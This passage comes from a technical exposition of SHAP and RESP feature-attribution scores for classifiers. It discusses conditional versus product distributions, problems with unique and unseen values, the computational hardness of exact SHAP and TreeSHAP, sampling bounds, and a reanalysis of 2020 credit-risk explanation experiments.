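The outline also changes the stopping test so that the search stops only when all the matching rows have the same output as e*. The printed version stops when their average output equals L(e*), which is safe for labels of 0 and 1 but can stop the search too early for a model that returns other numbers. For example, if e* has output 0.4 and the matching rows have outputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the average is 0.4 and the printed version stops even though the outputs differ.

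The main text of the paper describes the shortcut correctly, and the program used for the experiments may have implemented it correctly too. Anyone who reimplements the method can check whether the scores add up to L(e*) minus the average label.

### Why SHAP still has rows to average

The levels of a SHAP score, one for each number ℓ of known features, show why SHAP can work on a dataset that is too sparse for RESP. Each level has a total weight of 1/n because it contains $\binom{n-1}{\ell}$ sets with equal weights:

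$$\binom{n-1}{\ell} \cdot \frac{\ell!\,(n-\ell-1)!}{n!} = \frac{(n-1)!}{n!} = \frac{1}{n}$$

Mase and colleagues make this visible by writing the Shapley formula with a factor of 1/n in front and each set's contribution divided by the number of sets of its size.

Every level has the same total weight. With 23 features, a single set of 11 known features has a weight of only about 6·10⁻⁸, but there are 705,432 such sets, so their total weight is 1/23. The 2020 paper says that most of the weight is in the first and last levels because the weights of the middle levels fall exponentially, but only the weights of individual sets fall this way.

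The link between the top level and COUNTER is Proposition 4.2 of the paper:

$$\mathrm{SHAP}(e^*, F, n-1) = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{COUNTER}(e^*, F)$$

In the ten-row example, the bottom level gives A a score of 0.25. The top level adds 0.1, half of A's COUNTER of 0.2. The printed pseudocode leaves out this addition.

The levels differ greatly in how many features a row must match. In the earlier example of 30 features with 10 values each and 10,000 rows, suppose that the features are independent and all values are equally common. About 1,000 rows then match e* on any one feature, 100 on any two, 10 on any three and 1 on any four. COUNTER needs rows that match on 29. SHAP can do without that level because others have plenty of rows, whereas RESP's only alternative is to use larger contingency sets.

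If e* is in the dataset, its own row always matches. Once about five features are known, that row is usually the only match, so v(S) is L(e*) and every further contribution is zero. Roughly the first five of the 30 levels therefore determine the scores. In real data, dependence between features usually keeps other rows matching for longer, but the contributions still eventually become zero.

The scores still add up to L(e*) minus the average label, since in every order the expected label reaches L(e*) within the first few features. But they can't reflect effects that appear only when many features are known. If the classifier uses income only for clients with a particular combination of ten other values, the dataset probably has no rows that could show this.

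Deleting the row (0,1) from the example, which leaves nine rows, reduced A's COUNTER to 0 and doubled its RESP score to 0.4. The same deletion lowers A's SHAP score from 0.35 to 2/9, or about 0.22, all of which comes from the bottom level. B's SHAP score rises from 0.15 to the same 0.22, because every remaining client with B = 1 also has A = 1, so either value is enough to predict the label. The low levels keep A's score above zero, but they no longer distinguish A, which the model uses, from B, which it ignores.

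### When every value is unique

This loss of distinction is complete when e* shares none of its values with any other row. Knowing any single feature then leaves only e*'s own row. Whichever feature comes first in an order gets the whole difference between L(e*) and the average label, and all later features get nothing. Each feature comes first in 1/n of the orders, so

$$\mathrm{SHAP}(e^*, F) = \frac{L(e^*) - \mathbb{E}[L(e)]}{n} \quad \text{for every feature } F$$

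Sundararajan and Najmi state this in Remark 3.2 of their paper. The scores are all equal, so the model affects their size but not their ranking.

Suppose a bank refuses every client with an income below 50K and ignores age. It has four clients, and we want to explain the refusal of client 1.

| Client | Age | Income | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (e*) | 30 | 40K | 1 |
| 2 | 31 | 70K | 0 |
| 3 | 45 | 42K | 1 |
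| 4 | 50 | 90K | 0 |

No two clients have the same age or the same income, so either value alone identifies the client and therefore the label. The average label is 0.5, and SHAP splits the difference between the client's label and that average equally. Age and income each get 0.25, although only income matters. More clients wouldn't help if the bank recorded income to the cent and age to the day.

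Sundararajan and Najmi examined this problem with data on 442 diabetes patients and a linear model that used only three of the ten features. In the original data, patients shared some values, and the scores differed between features. Adding a tiny amount of noise made every value unique, and all ten features then got identical scores, even though the model's predictions barely changed. Bertossi and colleagues ran into the same problem with card transactions, where conditioning on one feature often left a single row. They grouped the values into buckets, but the number of buckets then affected the scores.

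One feature with a different value in each row is enough to distort the scores. Suppose we add a customer number to the ten-row table. The number identifies the client and therefore the label. For e* = (1,1), A's score falls from 0.35 to 0.2 and B's from 0.15 to 0.1, while the customer number gets 0.2, the same as A, which is the only feature the model uses.

A rare value has a weaker form of this effect. If John is one of two plumbers in the data, only two rows match his occupation, and one of them is his own. His occupation then gets credit for his refusal partly because it identifies him.

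### An entity outside the dataset

A new applicant may not match any row in the data on all features, which leaves v of the full set undefined. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* sets an average to zero when its condition has probability zero. This convention is convenient for proofs about computational complexity, but it gives the wrong total for an entity outside the data. In each order, the contributions change the value from the average label to zero instead of to L(e*), so the scores add up to −𝔼[L(e)] whether or not the bank refused the applicant.

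Suppose the four (1,1) rows are missing from the ten-row table, leaving four (0,0) rows, one (1,0) and one (0,1). The average label is 1/6. A client with A = 1 and B = 1 applies and is refused. The scores should add up to 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83.

| Treatment of the new client | SHAP(A) | SHAP(B) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| v(A, B) = 0 by convention | 0.42 | −0.58 | −0.17 |
| v(A, B) = L(e*) = 1 | 0.92 | −0.08 | 0.83 |
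| New client added as a seventh row | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.71 |

The second line follows *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023), which defines v of the full set as the model's output for e*. This restores the correct sum. The sum is also correct in the third line, since the extra row raises the average label to 2/7. But that row changes B's score from negative to positive, because only one other client has B = 1.

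Defining the value for the full set of features is enough only if every smaller set has matching rows. In the example with 30 features, most sets of five or more have no matching rows for a new applicant. Using L(e*) for these sets too keeps the sum correct and has the same effect as adding the applicant to the data with a negligible weight. In SQL, this substitution has to be written explicitly, because `AVG` returns null when there are no rows.

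The drawback is that SHAP also credits a feature for having an unusual value. If nobody else in the data has the applicant's occupation, knowing the occupation alone moves the average to L(e*), even if the classifier ignores occupation.

### Near matches and their width

A common remedy for unique values is to count similar rows as matches. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a person who is 5.879 feet tall. Few others, if any, will have exactly that height, but many may be within 0.025 feet of it. Chen and colleagues note that the right width for this range is not obvious, and that it may be undesirable for an explanation to depend on it.

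The four bank clients show how much the width can matter. If we average the labels of all clients who are close enough to client 1, the scores are:

| What counts as a match | SHAP(age) | SHAP(income) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the same value | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Within 5 years or 5K | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Within 20 years or 30K | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The middle width gives income all the credit, which is the answer we would want. At the widest setting, client 2, who earns 70K and got the loan, counts as similar to client 1 in income. The average over clients who match on both features is then 2/3 instead of 1, so the scores no longer add up to L(e*) minus the average label. If the width included everyone, every score would be zero.

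This is how cohort Shapley works with numerical features. Its scores explain the difference between the average for the final cohort and the average for everyone, rather than the output for e* itself. Mase and colleagues allow a fixed width, a width proportional to the value, or bins. With bins, the method is ordinary conditional SHAP on the binned data. For the number of bins, they cite work on related statistical problems, none of which involved explaining a classifier. That work found that three groups can be enough to approximate a regression slope and that using more than five or ten adds little.

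They think binning is more transparent than fitting a second black box to estimate the conditional averages. Their earlier paper, *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019), says that relying on a chosen definition of similarity can be an advantage but may also be a burden. An auditor can at least inspect the bins to see whom the method compared a person with.

Sundararajan and Najmi tried smoothing widths of 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations on the diabetes data. They found that the scores changed noticeably between the two and concluded that it was still unclear how much to smooth.

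*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) replaces the sharp boundary with weights that decrease with distance. The weight of a row x is

$$w_S(e^*, x) = \exp\left(-\frac{D_S(e^*, x)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where D_S is the distance between the row and e* on the known features, adjusted for their scales, their correlations and their number. The method doesn't average the labels of the nearby rows. It copies their values for the absent features into e*, runs the model on the result and takes the weighted average. With all features known, there is nothing to copy, so v is the model's output for e* and the scores have the correct sum. But the copied values can produce entities that aren't in the data, which cohort Shapley avoids.

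A small width σ gives averages with high variance because they rely on a few close rows, while a large σ adds bias by including rows far from e*. As σ grows without limit, all rows get the same weight, and the method becomes interventional SHAP. The width thus controls how much the explanation accounts for dependence between known and absent features.

A statistical criterion can choose σ from the data, but it has to be computed for every set of known features and every entity. To save time, the 2019 paper tried using one σ for all sets of the same size, which was still slow, and then a fixed σ of 0.1. The distance measure also requires numerical features. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* suggests other distances or numerical encodings for categories such as occupation, though encodings add dimensions and computing time.

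In the 2019 experiments, the weighted method worked very well when only a few features were known, but methods that assume a particular form for the distribution did better when more were known. If each of 30 independent features has three equally common bins, 10,000 rows give about one or two matches on eight features. With ten bins, they give about one match on four features. Near matches make more of the low levels usable, but COUNTER's level still has no data.

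The *shapr* package for conditional SHAP still offers the method, alongside fitted models of the distribution. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025), who describe the package, note that almost all other packages compute only interventional SHAP.

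## What exact SHAP costs under each distribution

Bertossi and colleagues use the dataset as the distribution, despite the problems of unique values and missing matches, because exact SHAP scores are too hard to compute on the product distribution. Their Theorem 5.1 states that this computation is *#P-hard*, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for such problems, one whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the input's size, and few researchers expect to find one. Bertossi and colleagues conclude that "we cannot hope to compute the SHAP-score" on the product distribution.

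### Theorem 5.1

The proof uses classifiers of a very simple kind, called *monotone 2CNF* formulas. Each is a list of conditions that must all hold, and each condition asks for at least one of two features to be 1. For example, a bank might refuse every client who has

(high debt or low income) and (low income or many inquiries).

Counting the combinations of feature values that satisfy such a formula is #P-hard. To turn this into a statement about SHAP, take a dataset with two rows, one all zeros and one all ones. Every feature is then 1 half the time, so the product distribution gives all 2ⁿ combinations the same probability, and the average label is the number of solutions divided by 2ⁿ. Let e* be the client with every feature equal to 1, who satisfies every condition and so has label 1. SHAP scores add up to L(e*) minus the average label, which gives

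$$\text{number of solutions} = 2^n \Big( 1 - \sum_F \mathrm{SHAP}(e^*, F) \Big)$$

In the bank example, low income has a score of 5/24 and the other two features have 1/12 each. The scores add up to 3/8, so the formula has 8 · 5/8 = 5 solutions. With three features we could have listed them by hand. With a hundred, a fast method for SHAP would also be a fast method for counting. (The published proof announces this reduction in the wrong direction, but its calculation is the one above.)

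On the two-row dataset itself, SHAP is trivial. Knowing any one value leaves only e*'s own row, so each feature gets 1/(2n).

If we can only query the classifier, an exact method under a product of marginals has to query every combination of values with positive probability, because changing any of their labels changes the average label, which the sum of the scores depends on. In the example with 30 features of 10 values each, an exact method needs 10³⁰ calls, whereas the empirical distribution requires labels only for the rows in the data. Bertossi and colleagues wanted scores for black boxes, so their conclusion holds for exact scores. Theorem 5.1 shows that access to the classifier's formula doesn't always help.

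But it does help for some classifiers. Schleich and Suciu, two of the paper's authors, then worked out which ones with Van den Broeck and Lykov.

### SHAP costs as much as an expected value

*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* shows that, on product distributions, computing SHAP takes the same time as computing the model's expected value, up to polynomial factors. We have just seen one direction, that the expected value can be computed from the SHAP scores. The other direction, computing the scores from expected values, is more surprising because a SHAP score combines averages for exponentially many sets of known features.

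Suppose all n features are binary and e* has the value 1 everywhere. To score a feature F that is 1 with probability p, write L₁ and L₀ for the classifier with F fixed at 1 and at 0. For either of these, which we call G, let V_k(G) be the sum of the average outputs over all sets S of k known features other than F:

$$V_k(G) = \sum_{|S|=k} \mathbb{E}\left[\,G(e) \mid e_S = e^*_S\,\right]$$

Before F is known, the average is a mixture of L₁ with weight p and L₀ with weight 1 − p. Afterwards it is the average of L₁ alone. The SHAP score is therefore

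$$\mathrm{SHAP}(e^*, F) = (1-p) \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \frac{k!\,(n-k-1)!}{n!} \big[\, V_k(L_1) - V_k(L_0) \,\big]$$

This leaves only 2n unknown numbers, but each is a sum over many sets. To get them without visiting the sets, pick a number z > 0 and draw the features in a new way. Each feature other than F takes e*'s value outright with probability z/(1+z), and otherwise we draw it as usual. The features are still independent, so this is just another product distribution, in which feature j is 1 with probability (p_j + z)/(1 + z). Any particular set of k features is the one we set outright with probability z^k/(1+z)^{n−1}. Writing 𝔼_z for an average over the new distribution, we get

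$$(1+z)^{n-1}\, \mathbb{E}_z[G] = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} z^k\, V_k(G)$$

The right-hand side is a polynomial in z of degree n − 1, and its coefficients are the numbers we want. Its values at n points determine those coefficients, so n expected values for L₁ and n for L₀ are enough. With 30 features, each score takes 60 expected values, while the definition sums over 2²⁹ sets, or more than 500 million.

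The bank example shows the method at work. To score low income, fix it at 0. The bank then refuses only clients with both high debt and many inquiries, so

$$(1+z)^2\, \mathbb{E}_z[L_0] = \left(\tfrac{1}{2} + z\right)^2 = \tfrac{1}{4} + z + z^2$$

and the three sums for L₀ are 1/4, 1 and 1. With low income fixed at 1, the bank refuses everyone, and the sums are 1, 2 and 1. The differences are 3/4, 1 and 0, with weights 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3. They add up to 5/12, and multiplying by 1 − p = 1/2 gives 5/24, as before.

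The result also covers features with more than two values. On a product distribution, SHAP depends only on whether each feature matches e*, so we can merge a feature's other values into one and average the output over them.

### Which models are easy

Exact SHAP on the product distribution is feasible if and only if we can average the model's output over independent features. For linear regression we can, because the average output is the output at the average feature values. We can also do this for a decision tree, because each entity follows exactly one path to a leaf and the probability of a path is a product of single-feature probabilities. The average output is then the sum over leaves of probability times output. The same method works for an ensemble that adds or averages the outputs of many trees, since the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

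Computing the average output of a logistic regression is #P-hard even when all combinations of feature values are equally likely. The proof starts from the problem of counting the ways to split a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. For the numbers 1, 2 and 3, one binary feature per number indicates whether it is in the first group. With large enough weights, a logistic regression returns almost 1 if the first group's sum exceeds 3, half the total, and almost 0 otherwise. Three of the eight possible groups have sums above 3, so the average output is about 3/8. By symmetry, three have sums below 3, which leaves two with a sum of exactly 3, {3} and {1, 2}. The number of equal splits can therefore be calculated from the average output.

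Computing exact SHAP is also #P-hard for naive Bayes classifiers and for neural networks with sigmoid activations, which include logistic regression as a special case. This hardness is for the worst case, which here needs weights with many digits. If a bank's model gives each of 30 features between 0 and 100 whole points and applies the logistic function to the total, the total has at most 3,001 possible values. Exact SHAP is then easy to compute, because a program can work out the exact probabilities of those values one feature at a time.

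The difficulty of computing exact SHAP also depends on which output the bank explains. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* that exact SHAP is #P-hard for tree ensembles that vote on a label, even with independent features. The earlier result covers only ensembles whose output is a sum or an average. A bank with a boosted tree model can therefore compute exact SHAP scores for the model's numerical risk score in polynomial time, but has no such method for the label it gets by applying a threshold to that score.

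Arenas, Barceló, Bertossi and colleagues (2020), in *The Tractability of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations over Deterministic and Decomposable Boolean Circuits*, found a similar boundary for yes-or-no classifiers built from logic gates. A circuit is *decomposable* if the inputs of each AND gate depend on separate features, and *deterministic* if no two inputs of an OR gate can be true at once. Their example circuit accepts a conference paper if it follows the guidelines and either has a deep theoretical result, or has no such result but offers both a new framework and nice applications. The OR gate is deterministic because a paper can't both have a deep theoretical result and lack one.

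Their algorithm computes SHAP scores without calling a separate procedure for expected values. For uniform probabilities, it moves up through the circuit and counts, at each gate, the accepted combinations that agree with e* on exactly k features, for every k. At an OR gate, it adds the counts of the two inputs, since no combination satisfies both. At an AND gate, the inputs share no features, so it multiplies their counts for each way of dividing the k agreements between them and adds the products. At a NOT gate, it subtracts the input's count from the number of all combinations with k agreements. For other product distributions, it carries probabilities up the circuit in a similar way.

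Removing either property makes the problem #P-hard. Decision trees and several kinds of decision diagram have both. A program can also translate some other classifiers, such as binary neural networks, into such circuits, but Arenas and colleagues note that the translation can take a lot of computation.

### Why a small dataset is still hard

Theorem 11 of *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* shows that computing exact SHAP on a dataset is #P-hard, even for a model that only returns the value of one feature. The expected value of any model is easy to compute on a dataset, because one pass over the rows is enough. The equivalence between SHAP and expected values therefore doesn't carry over to datasets, unless #P-hard problems can be solved in polynomial time.

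Each average v(S) still takes little computation, but there are exponentially many sets S, and the sum depends on how many sets of each size match how many rows. For example, if a model returns 1 for a single row of the data and 0 for all the others, and that row matches e* on S, then v(S) is 1 divided by the number of rows that match e* on S. Computing a SHAP score therefore requires counting the sets of k features that have exactly one matching row, exactly two, and so on. Any model's scores are a weighted sum of the scores for such single-row models, so the model affects them only through its labels for the rows.

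The proof relates these numbers to the number of ways to choose some rows and some features so that every chosen row matches e* on every chosen feature. In the ten-row example, choosing no features allows any of the 2¹⁰ sets of rows. Choosing A alone allows 2⁵, as does choosing B alone, and choosing both allows 2⁴, for a total of 1,104. This total is the number of solutions of a monotone 2CNF formula with a variable for each row and each feature and a clause for each mismatch. In Theorem 5.1 the hard formula was the classifier, but here it comes from the pattern of matches in the data, so simplifying the classifier can't remove it.

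Computing exact SHAP on a dataset with very few rows would be easy, since a program could go through sets of rows instead of sets of features. Hard cases need many rows and many features, and the pruned search still handled the 23 features of the 2020 credit dataset easily. Bertossi and colleagues divided those features into 165 buckets, which allow up to about 5·10¹⁹ combinations under the product distribution. Exact SHAP is #P-hard in general under both distributions, but for a black box with a few dozen many-valued features, it is practical only under the dataset distribution.

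For decision trees the advantage is reversed, because exact SHAP takes polynomial time on the product distribution but is #P-hard on the dataset. Complexity is therefore not a general reason to avoid the product distribution, which the 2020 paper rejected, and for trees it is a reason to use it.

### The TreeSHAP claim

Theorem 11 also settled a dispute about TreeSHAP. Lundberg, Erion and Lee presented it in 2018 as a polynomial-time algorithm that computes exact SHAP scores for tree models by conditioning on the known features. To find v(S), the algorithm walks down the tree and follows e*'s branch at each split on a known feature. At a split on an absent feature, it takes both branches and weights them by the number of data rows that went each way.

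Users pointed out in online discussions that this doesn't give the conditional average. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* demonstrates the error with six rows: (0,0) twice, (0,1) once, (1,0) once and (1,1) twice. The tree splits on X₁ first and then on X₂. If only X₂ = 0 is known, the X₁ = 0 branch should have weight 2/3, because two of the three matching rows have X₁ = 0. But the algorithm reaches the X₁ split before it uses X₂, and all six rows divide evenly there, so it gives each branch a weight of 1/2. If only X₁ = 0 is known, the algorithm follows that branch and then uses the correct weights, 2/3 and 1/3. The result can therefore depend on which feature the tree tests first.

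In the ten-row example, a tree for L = A never tests B, so when only B = 1 is known, the algorithm returns 0.5 instead of 0.8. Its scores are 0.5 for A and 0 for B, while conditional SHAP gives 0.35 and 0.15.

Correcting the weights would make TreeSHAP slow. A tree can store any dataset in roughly the space of the dataset itself, so the problem TreeSHAP was designed to solve is #P-hard, and no change can make the algorithm both exact and polynomial-time unless every #P problem can be solved in polynomial time. On a product distribution, exact SHAP values for trees can be computed in polynomial time, as claimed, and Arenas and colleagues prove this in full for binary features.

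### Sampling instead of exact computation

All these results concern exact scores, and a bank rarely needs to know that a score is 0.2083 and not 0.21. Estimating SHAP on the product distribution is straightforward for any classifier:

1. Draw an entity e from the product distribution and put the features in random order.
2. Replace the values of e with those of e*, one feature at a time in that order, and record the label after each step.
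3. Treat each change in the label as one estimate of that feature's contribution, and average the estimates over many repetitions.

Because the features are independent, each estimate is correct on average. With labels of 0 and 1 it also lies between −1 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, applies. The estimated score is within ε of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of repetitions M satisfies

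$$M \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2} \ln \frac{2}{\delta}$$

2,952 repetitions are enough for an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, however many values each feature has. Reaching that confidence for all 30 features at once takes 5,673 repetitions, or about 170,000 classifier calls instead of 10³⁰.

The same bound holds for conditional SHAP on a dataset if we sample orders and compute each average from the matching rows. We can therefore approximate SHAP to this accuracy under either distribution. Bertossi and colleagues knew of approximations and, in an appendix, compared their scores with those from one of them. They also limited the size of RESP's contingency sets as a shortcut.

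Chen and colleagues write that methods that work for any model are more flexible but give results that vary randomly between runs, while methods designed for one kind of model are much faster. This variation can be awkward when a client asks for the same explanation twice, but fixing the random seed prevents it.

Sampling controls the *additive* error, so its estimates are unreliable for tiny scores. If the true score of Alice's birthplace is 0.0001, an estimate within 0.05 of it can't establish its sign. Reducing the error to 0.0001 would take more than 700 million repetitions.

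A stronger guarantee would bound the *relative* error, for example by requiring every estimate to be within 10% of the true score. *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barcelo and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time sampling method can offer this for all classifiers. This holds even for monotone DNF formulas, which accept an entity if it meets every requirement on at least one of several lists, with no requirement negated. The number of solutions of a DNF formula can be estimated efficiently with small relative error, so the equivalence between SHAP and expected values does not extend to approximations of this kind. A SHAP score is built from differences between averages, and if two averages are 0.5001 and 0.5000, knowing each to within 1% is not nearly enough to estimate their difference.

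Under similar assumptions, there is also no polynomial-time method for deciding which of two features of such a formula has the higher SHAP score. Sampling can still order any two features whose scores differ by more than twice the additive error, so the difficulty is limited to near ties. A client loses little if the bank reports two nearly tied features as equally important.

### Dropping the condition

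Redrawing a feature without conditioning removes the need for matching rows in RESP, and for SHAP it also changes the computational complexity. Interventional SHAP on a dataset averages *baseline SHAP* over the rows, where baseline SHAP takes all absent values from one fixed reference entity. So if baseline SHAP is easy to compute for a model, interventional SHAP is also easy to compute on any dataset.

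For a decision tree it is easy, because each leaf can be handled separately. Suppose that, to reach a certain leaf, a mixture of e* and the reference row has to take the features in a set P from e* and those in a set Q from the reference row. If no mixture reaches the leaf, it contributes nothing. Otherwise, a leaf with output 1 adds

$$\frac{(|P|-1)!\,|Q|!}{(|P|+|Q|)!} \;\text{ for each feature in } P, \qquad -\frac{|P|!\,(|Q|-1)!}{(|P|+|Q|)!} \;\text{ for each feature in } Q$$

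and nothing to the other features. A program adds this up over all leaves and averages over all rows, which takes polynomial time. Conditional SHAP for the same tree and the same data is #P-hard. Marzouk and colleagues confirm this gap for trees, linear regression and ensembles that output a number, and they extend the polynomial methods from datasets to a family of distributions with dependent features. They also state that the later TreeSHAP algorithm computes interventional SHAP on a dataset in polynomial time. Their summary lists the conditional problem on a dataset as NP-hard, which is weaker than what Theorem 11 establishes.

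For deterministic and decomposable circuits, the counts that Arenas and colleagues use also give baseline SHAP. When the features on which e* and the reference row agree are held fixed, every combination of the remaining features takes each value from one of those two rows.

Computing exact SHAP scores stays hard for other models even with a single reference entity. To show this for tree ensembles that vote, Marzouk and colleagues start from a logical formula with m conditions and add a feature X. Each condition has a tree that votes 1 if the condition holds and X = 1, and m − 1 other trees always vote 0. A majority of the 2m − 1 trees therefore votes 1 only if all m conditions hold and X = 1. When e* is all ones and the reference entity is all zeros, X has a positive score exactly when some combination of values satisfies the formula. The construction for RESP used an extra feature in the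 same way.

According to *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025), computing exact SHAP on a product distribution takes polynomial time for an ensemble with any fixed number k of voting trees. But the exponent grows with k, and the paper's hardness result makes it unlikely that any method avoids this. Exact SHAP may therefore be feasible for an ensemble of three trees but not for one of 500.

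For sigmoid networks, Marzouk and colleagues use weighted voting, in which each player has a number of votes and a coalition wins by reaching a quota. Deciding whether a given player can ever affect the outcome is hard, and a sigmoid network can approximate the vote closely enough for baseline SHAP to give the answer. A single logistic unit with large weights can too, so the argument also applies to logistic regression. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) examines how far parallel processors can speed up the SHAP computation, and presents its analysis as the first of its kind.

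The table summarizes the results for exact scores, and its last row covers sampling. "Hard" means that no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The product distribution has only one column because conditional and interventional SHAP give the same scores under it.

| Model | Product distribution | Dataset, interventional SHAP | Dataset, conditional SHAP |
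|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, decision trees, tree ensembles that output a sum or average | Polynomial | Polynomial | #P-hard |
| Deterministic and decomposable circuits | Polynomial | Polynomial | #P-hard |
| Tree ensembles that vote on a label | #P-hard | Hard | #P-hard |
| Logistic regression, sigmoid networks | #P-hard | Hard | #P-hard |
| Any classifier, by sampling | Small additive error | Small additive error | Small additive error |

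## The 2020 experiments on credit risk and card fraud

Bertossi and colleagues tested both scores on two financial datasets, computing RESP on the product distribution and SHAP on the dataset itself. Neither dataset comes with correct explanations, so they mostly measured how often two explanations of the same decision include the same features. For the credit data, they also had a third explanation, based on the model's internal weights.

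### Credit risk: 1,020 refused applicants

The first dataset comes from a public challenge by FICO, an American credit-scoring company. It describes 10,459 people by 23 numerical features and records whether each ever fell more than 90 days behind on a payment. Bertossi and colleagues removed 588 people with no usable values and set aside 1,975 of the rest for testing.

They wanted to reuse a model that Chaofan Chen, Cynthia Rudin and others had designed for this dataset. The published description lacked necessary details and the online demonstration didn't seem to follow it, so they rebuilt the model as best they could. It splits the values of the 23 features into 165 buckets and puts the features in ten groups, such as delinquency or credit inquiries. A logistic regression for each group turns its buckets into a risk between 0 and 1. Another logistic regression then combines the ten risks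 into one probability, and the model rejects anyone above 0.5. If we pick one late payer and one reliable payer at random, the model gives the late payer the higher risk about 81% of the time.

The model rejected 1,020 of the 1,975 test applicants. For each rejected applicant, the *white-box* explanation multiplies each group's risk by its weight in the second layer and picks the two groups with the highest products. It then selects up to two features from each group, choosing those whose buckets have the largest weights. RESP and SHAP use only the model's output labels.

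Bertossi and colleagues limited RESP's contingency sets to one feature, so 101 of the 1,020 applicants got no RESP explanation. They compared the top four features of two explanations using the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of shared features divided by the number of features in either set. Two sets of four features score 0.14 if they share one feature and 0.33 if they share two.

| Explanations compared | Average Jaccard coefficient |
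|---|---|
| White-box and RESP | 0.276 |
| White-box and SHAP | 0.213 |
| RESP and SHAP | 0.263 |

Two random sets of four out of 23 features would average about 0.11, so all three pairs agree more than random sets would. But 0.276 doesn't support the description of RESP in the paper's introduction as "very close to the white-box explanation", since two sets of four that share only two features would score higher. The white-box sets lower the coefficient a little because four of the ten groups contain only one feature, so a white-box set can have only three features and can't fully match a set of four.

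SHAP does better on a simpler count, sharing at least one top-four feature with the white-box explanation for 88.5% of applicants, against 86.8% for RESP. Most of the applicants for whom RESP shares no feature have no RESP explanation. Excluding all 101 applicants without one raises RESP's share to about 96%. Its average Jaccard coefficient with the white-box explanation would also rise, to about 0.31, if the published average counts those applicants as zero.

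### An external risk estimate of 61

The three explanations also differ in which feature they most often rank first. For both RESP and the white-box explanation, it is the number of months since the last credit inquiry, excluding inquiries from the past seven days. RESP's second most frequent top-ranked feature is ExternalRiskEstimate, an outside estimate of the applicant's credit risk, which the white-box explanation never ranks first.

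Bertossi and colleagues explain this with one applicant. Her ExternalRiskEstimate of 61 falls in the lowest bucket, which has a weight of 2.99, the highest of all her buckets. This feature forms its own group, with a risk of 0.83, a group weight of 1.57, and a product of 1.29. Her delinquency group has a lower risk, 0.68, but its group weight of 2.55 gives a product of 1.74. The white-box explanation therefore lists two delinquency features ahead of ExternalRiskEstimate. Any group with a weight of 2.55 has a product above 1.29 once its risk passes 0.51, so ExternalRiskEstimate is unlikely to come first.

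RESP looks at what would happen if the value were different. An estimate of 81 falls in a bucket with weight 0, and the published table contains enough numbers to follow the effect through the model:

| | Estimate of 61 | Estimate of 81 |
|---|---|---|
| Bucket weight | 2.99 | 0 |
| Risk of the group | 0.83 | 0.19 |
| Risk times group weight | 1.29 | 0.30 |
| Final probability | 0.61 | 0.37 |

The change reverses the refusal. By the same calculation, moving to any bucket with a weight below about 1.54 would also reverse it. On the product distribution, the RESP score of ExternalRiskEstimate is the share of people in such buckets.

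According to Bertossi and colleagues, neither of the two delinquency features could reverse the decision, because the weights of their buckets all lie between 1.5 and 1.9. But their table gives the applicant's buckets weights of 0.57 for the percentage of trades never delinquent and 1.00 for the worst recent delinquency, both outside that range. (The paper also lists these two features in the wrong order for its own ranking rule.) With the table's weights, moving the applicant to another bucket for the worst recent delinquency would reverse the decision if that bucket had a weight below about 0.23. The example shows that ExternalRiskEstimate is a counterfactual cause of this refusal, but it leaves open whether the delinquency features are too.

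The white-box explanation is therefore a poor standard for judging the other two. It shows which parts of the model contributed most to this applicant's risk, and an explanation that measures something else can differ from it without being wrong.

### Why SHAP never puts recent inquiries first

SHAP never ranks months since the last inquiry first, although RESP and the white-box explanation rank it first more often than any other feature. Bertossi and colleagues attribute this to the empirical distribution. They found that each value of this feature occurs with about as many good outcomes as bad ones in the test data. The model refused 52% of the test applicants overall, so knowing the value barely changes the average label, and the feature's contribution at level 0 is close to zero. At high levels, no other rows in the dataset match, so the contribution is zero. They disregard the levels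 in between, arguing that those levels have exponentially small weights.

That last step fails because every level has the same total weight, here 1/23. The result therefore depends on how many levels still have rows to compare. The 23 features have about seven buckets each. If the features were independent and the buckets equally common, about 275 of the 1,975 test applicants would match on one feature, 38 on two and five on three, and dependence usually leaves more. Levels 1, 2 and 3 can therefore contribute as much as level 0. An even split of outcomes at level 0 doesn't determine their contributions, because a feature that is uninformative about the label by itself may be very informative once another feature is known.

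Missing rows don't explain the even split either, since hundreds of people share each common value. It could come from dependence between features. If people with recent inquiries tend to have better records in other respects, the two effects could cancel in the data, even though a recent inquiry raises the risk of anyone whose other features stay fixed. A distribution without that dependence would reveal the effect at level 0. This gives some support to Bertossi and colleagues' conjecture that the feature's low rank would disappear under a better distribution.

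### What KernelSHAP draws from

An appendix to the same paper has evidence on this conjecture. Bertossi and colleagues compared their SHAP scores with those of KernelSHAP, which they describe as an approximation of SHAP. KernelSHAP also rarely ranks the feature "months since the last inquiry" first.

KernelSHAP avoids the sum over all sets of known features by fitting a linear regression. It looks for the numbers φ that minimize

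$$\sum_{S} \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)} \Big( v(S) - \varphi_0 - \sum_{j \in S} \varphi_j \Big)^2$$

and the solution, with the empty and full sets fitted exactly, is the vector of Shapley values. In practice it uses a sample of the sets. With 23 features, all the sets of one feature together have six times the weight of all the sets of eleven. This may look like support for the claim that middle levels count for little, but these are weights in a regression. In the Shapley values it produces, each level still counts equally.

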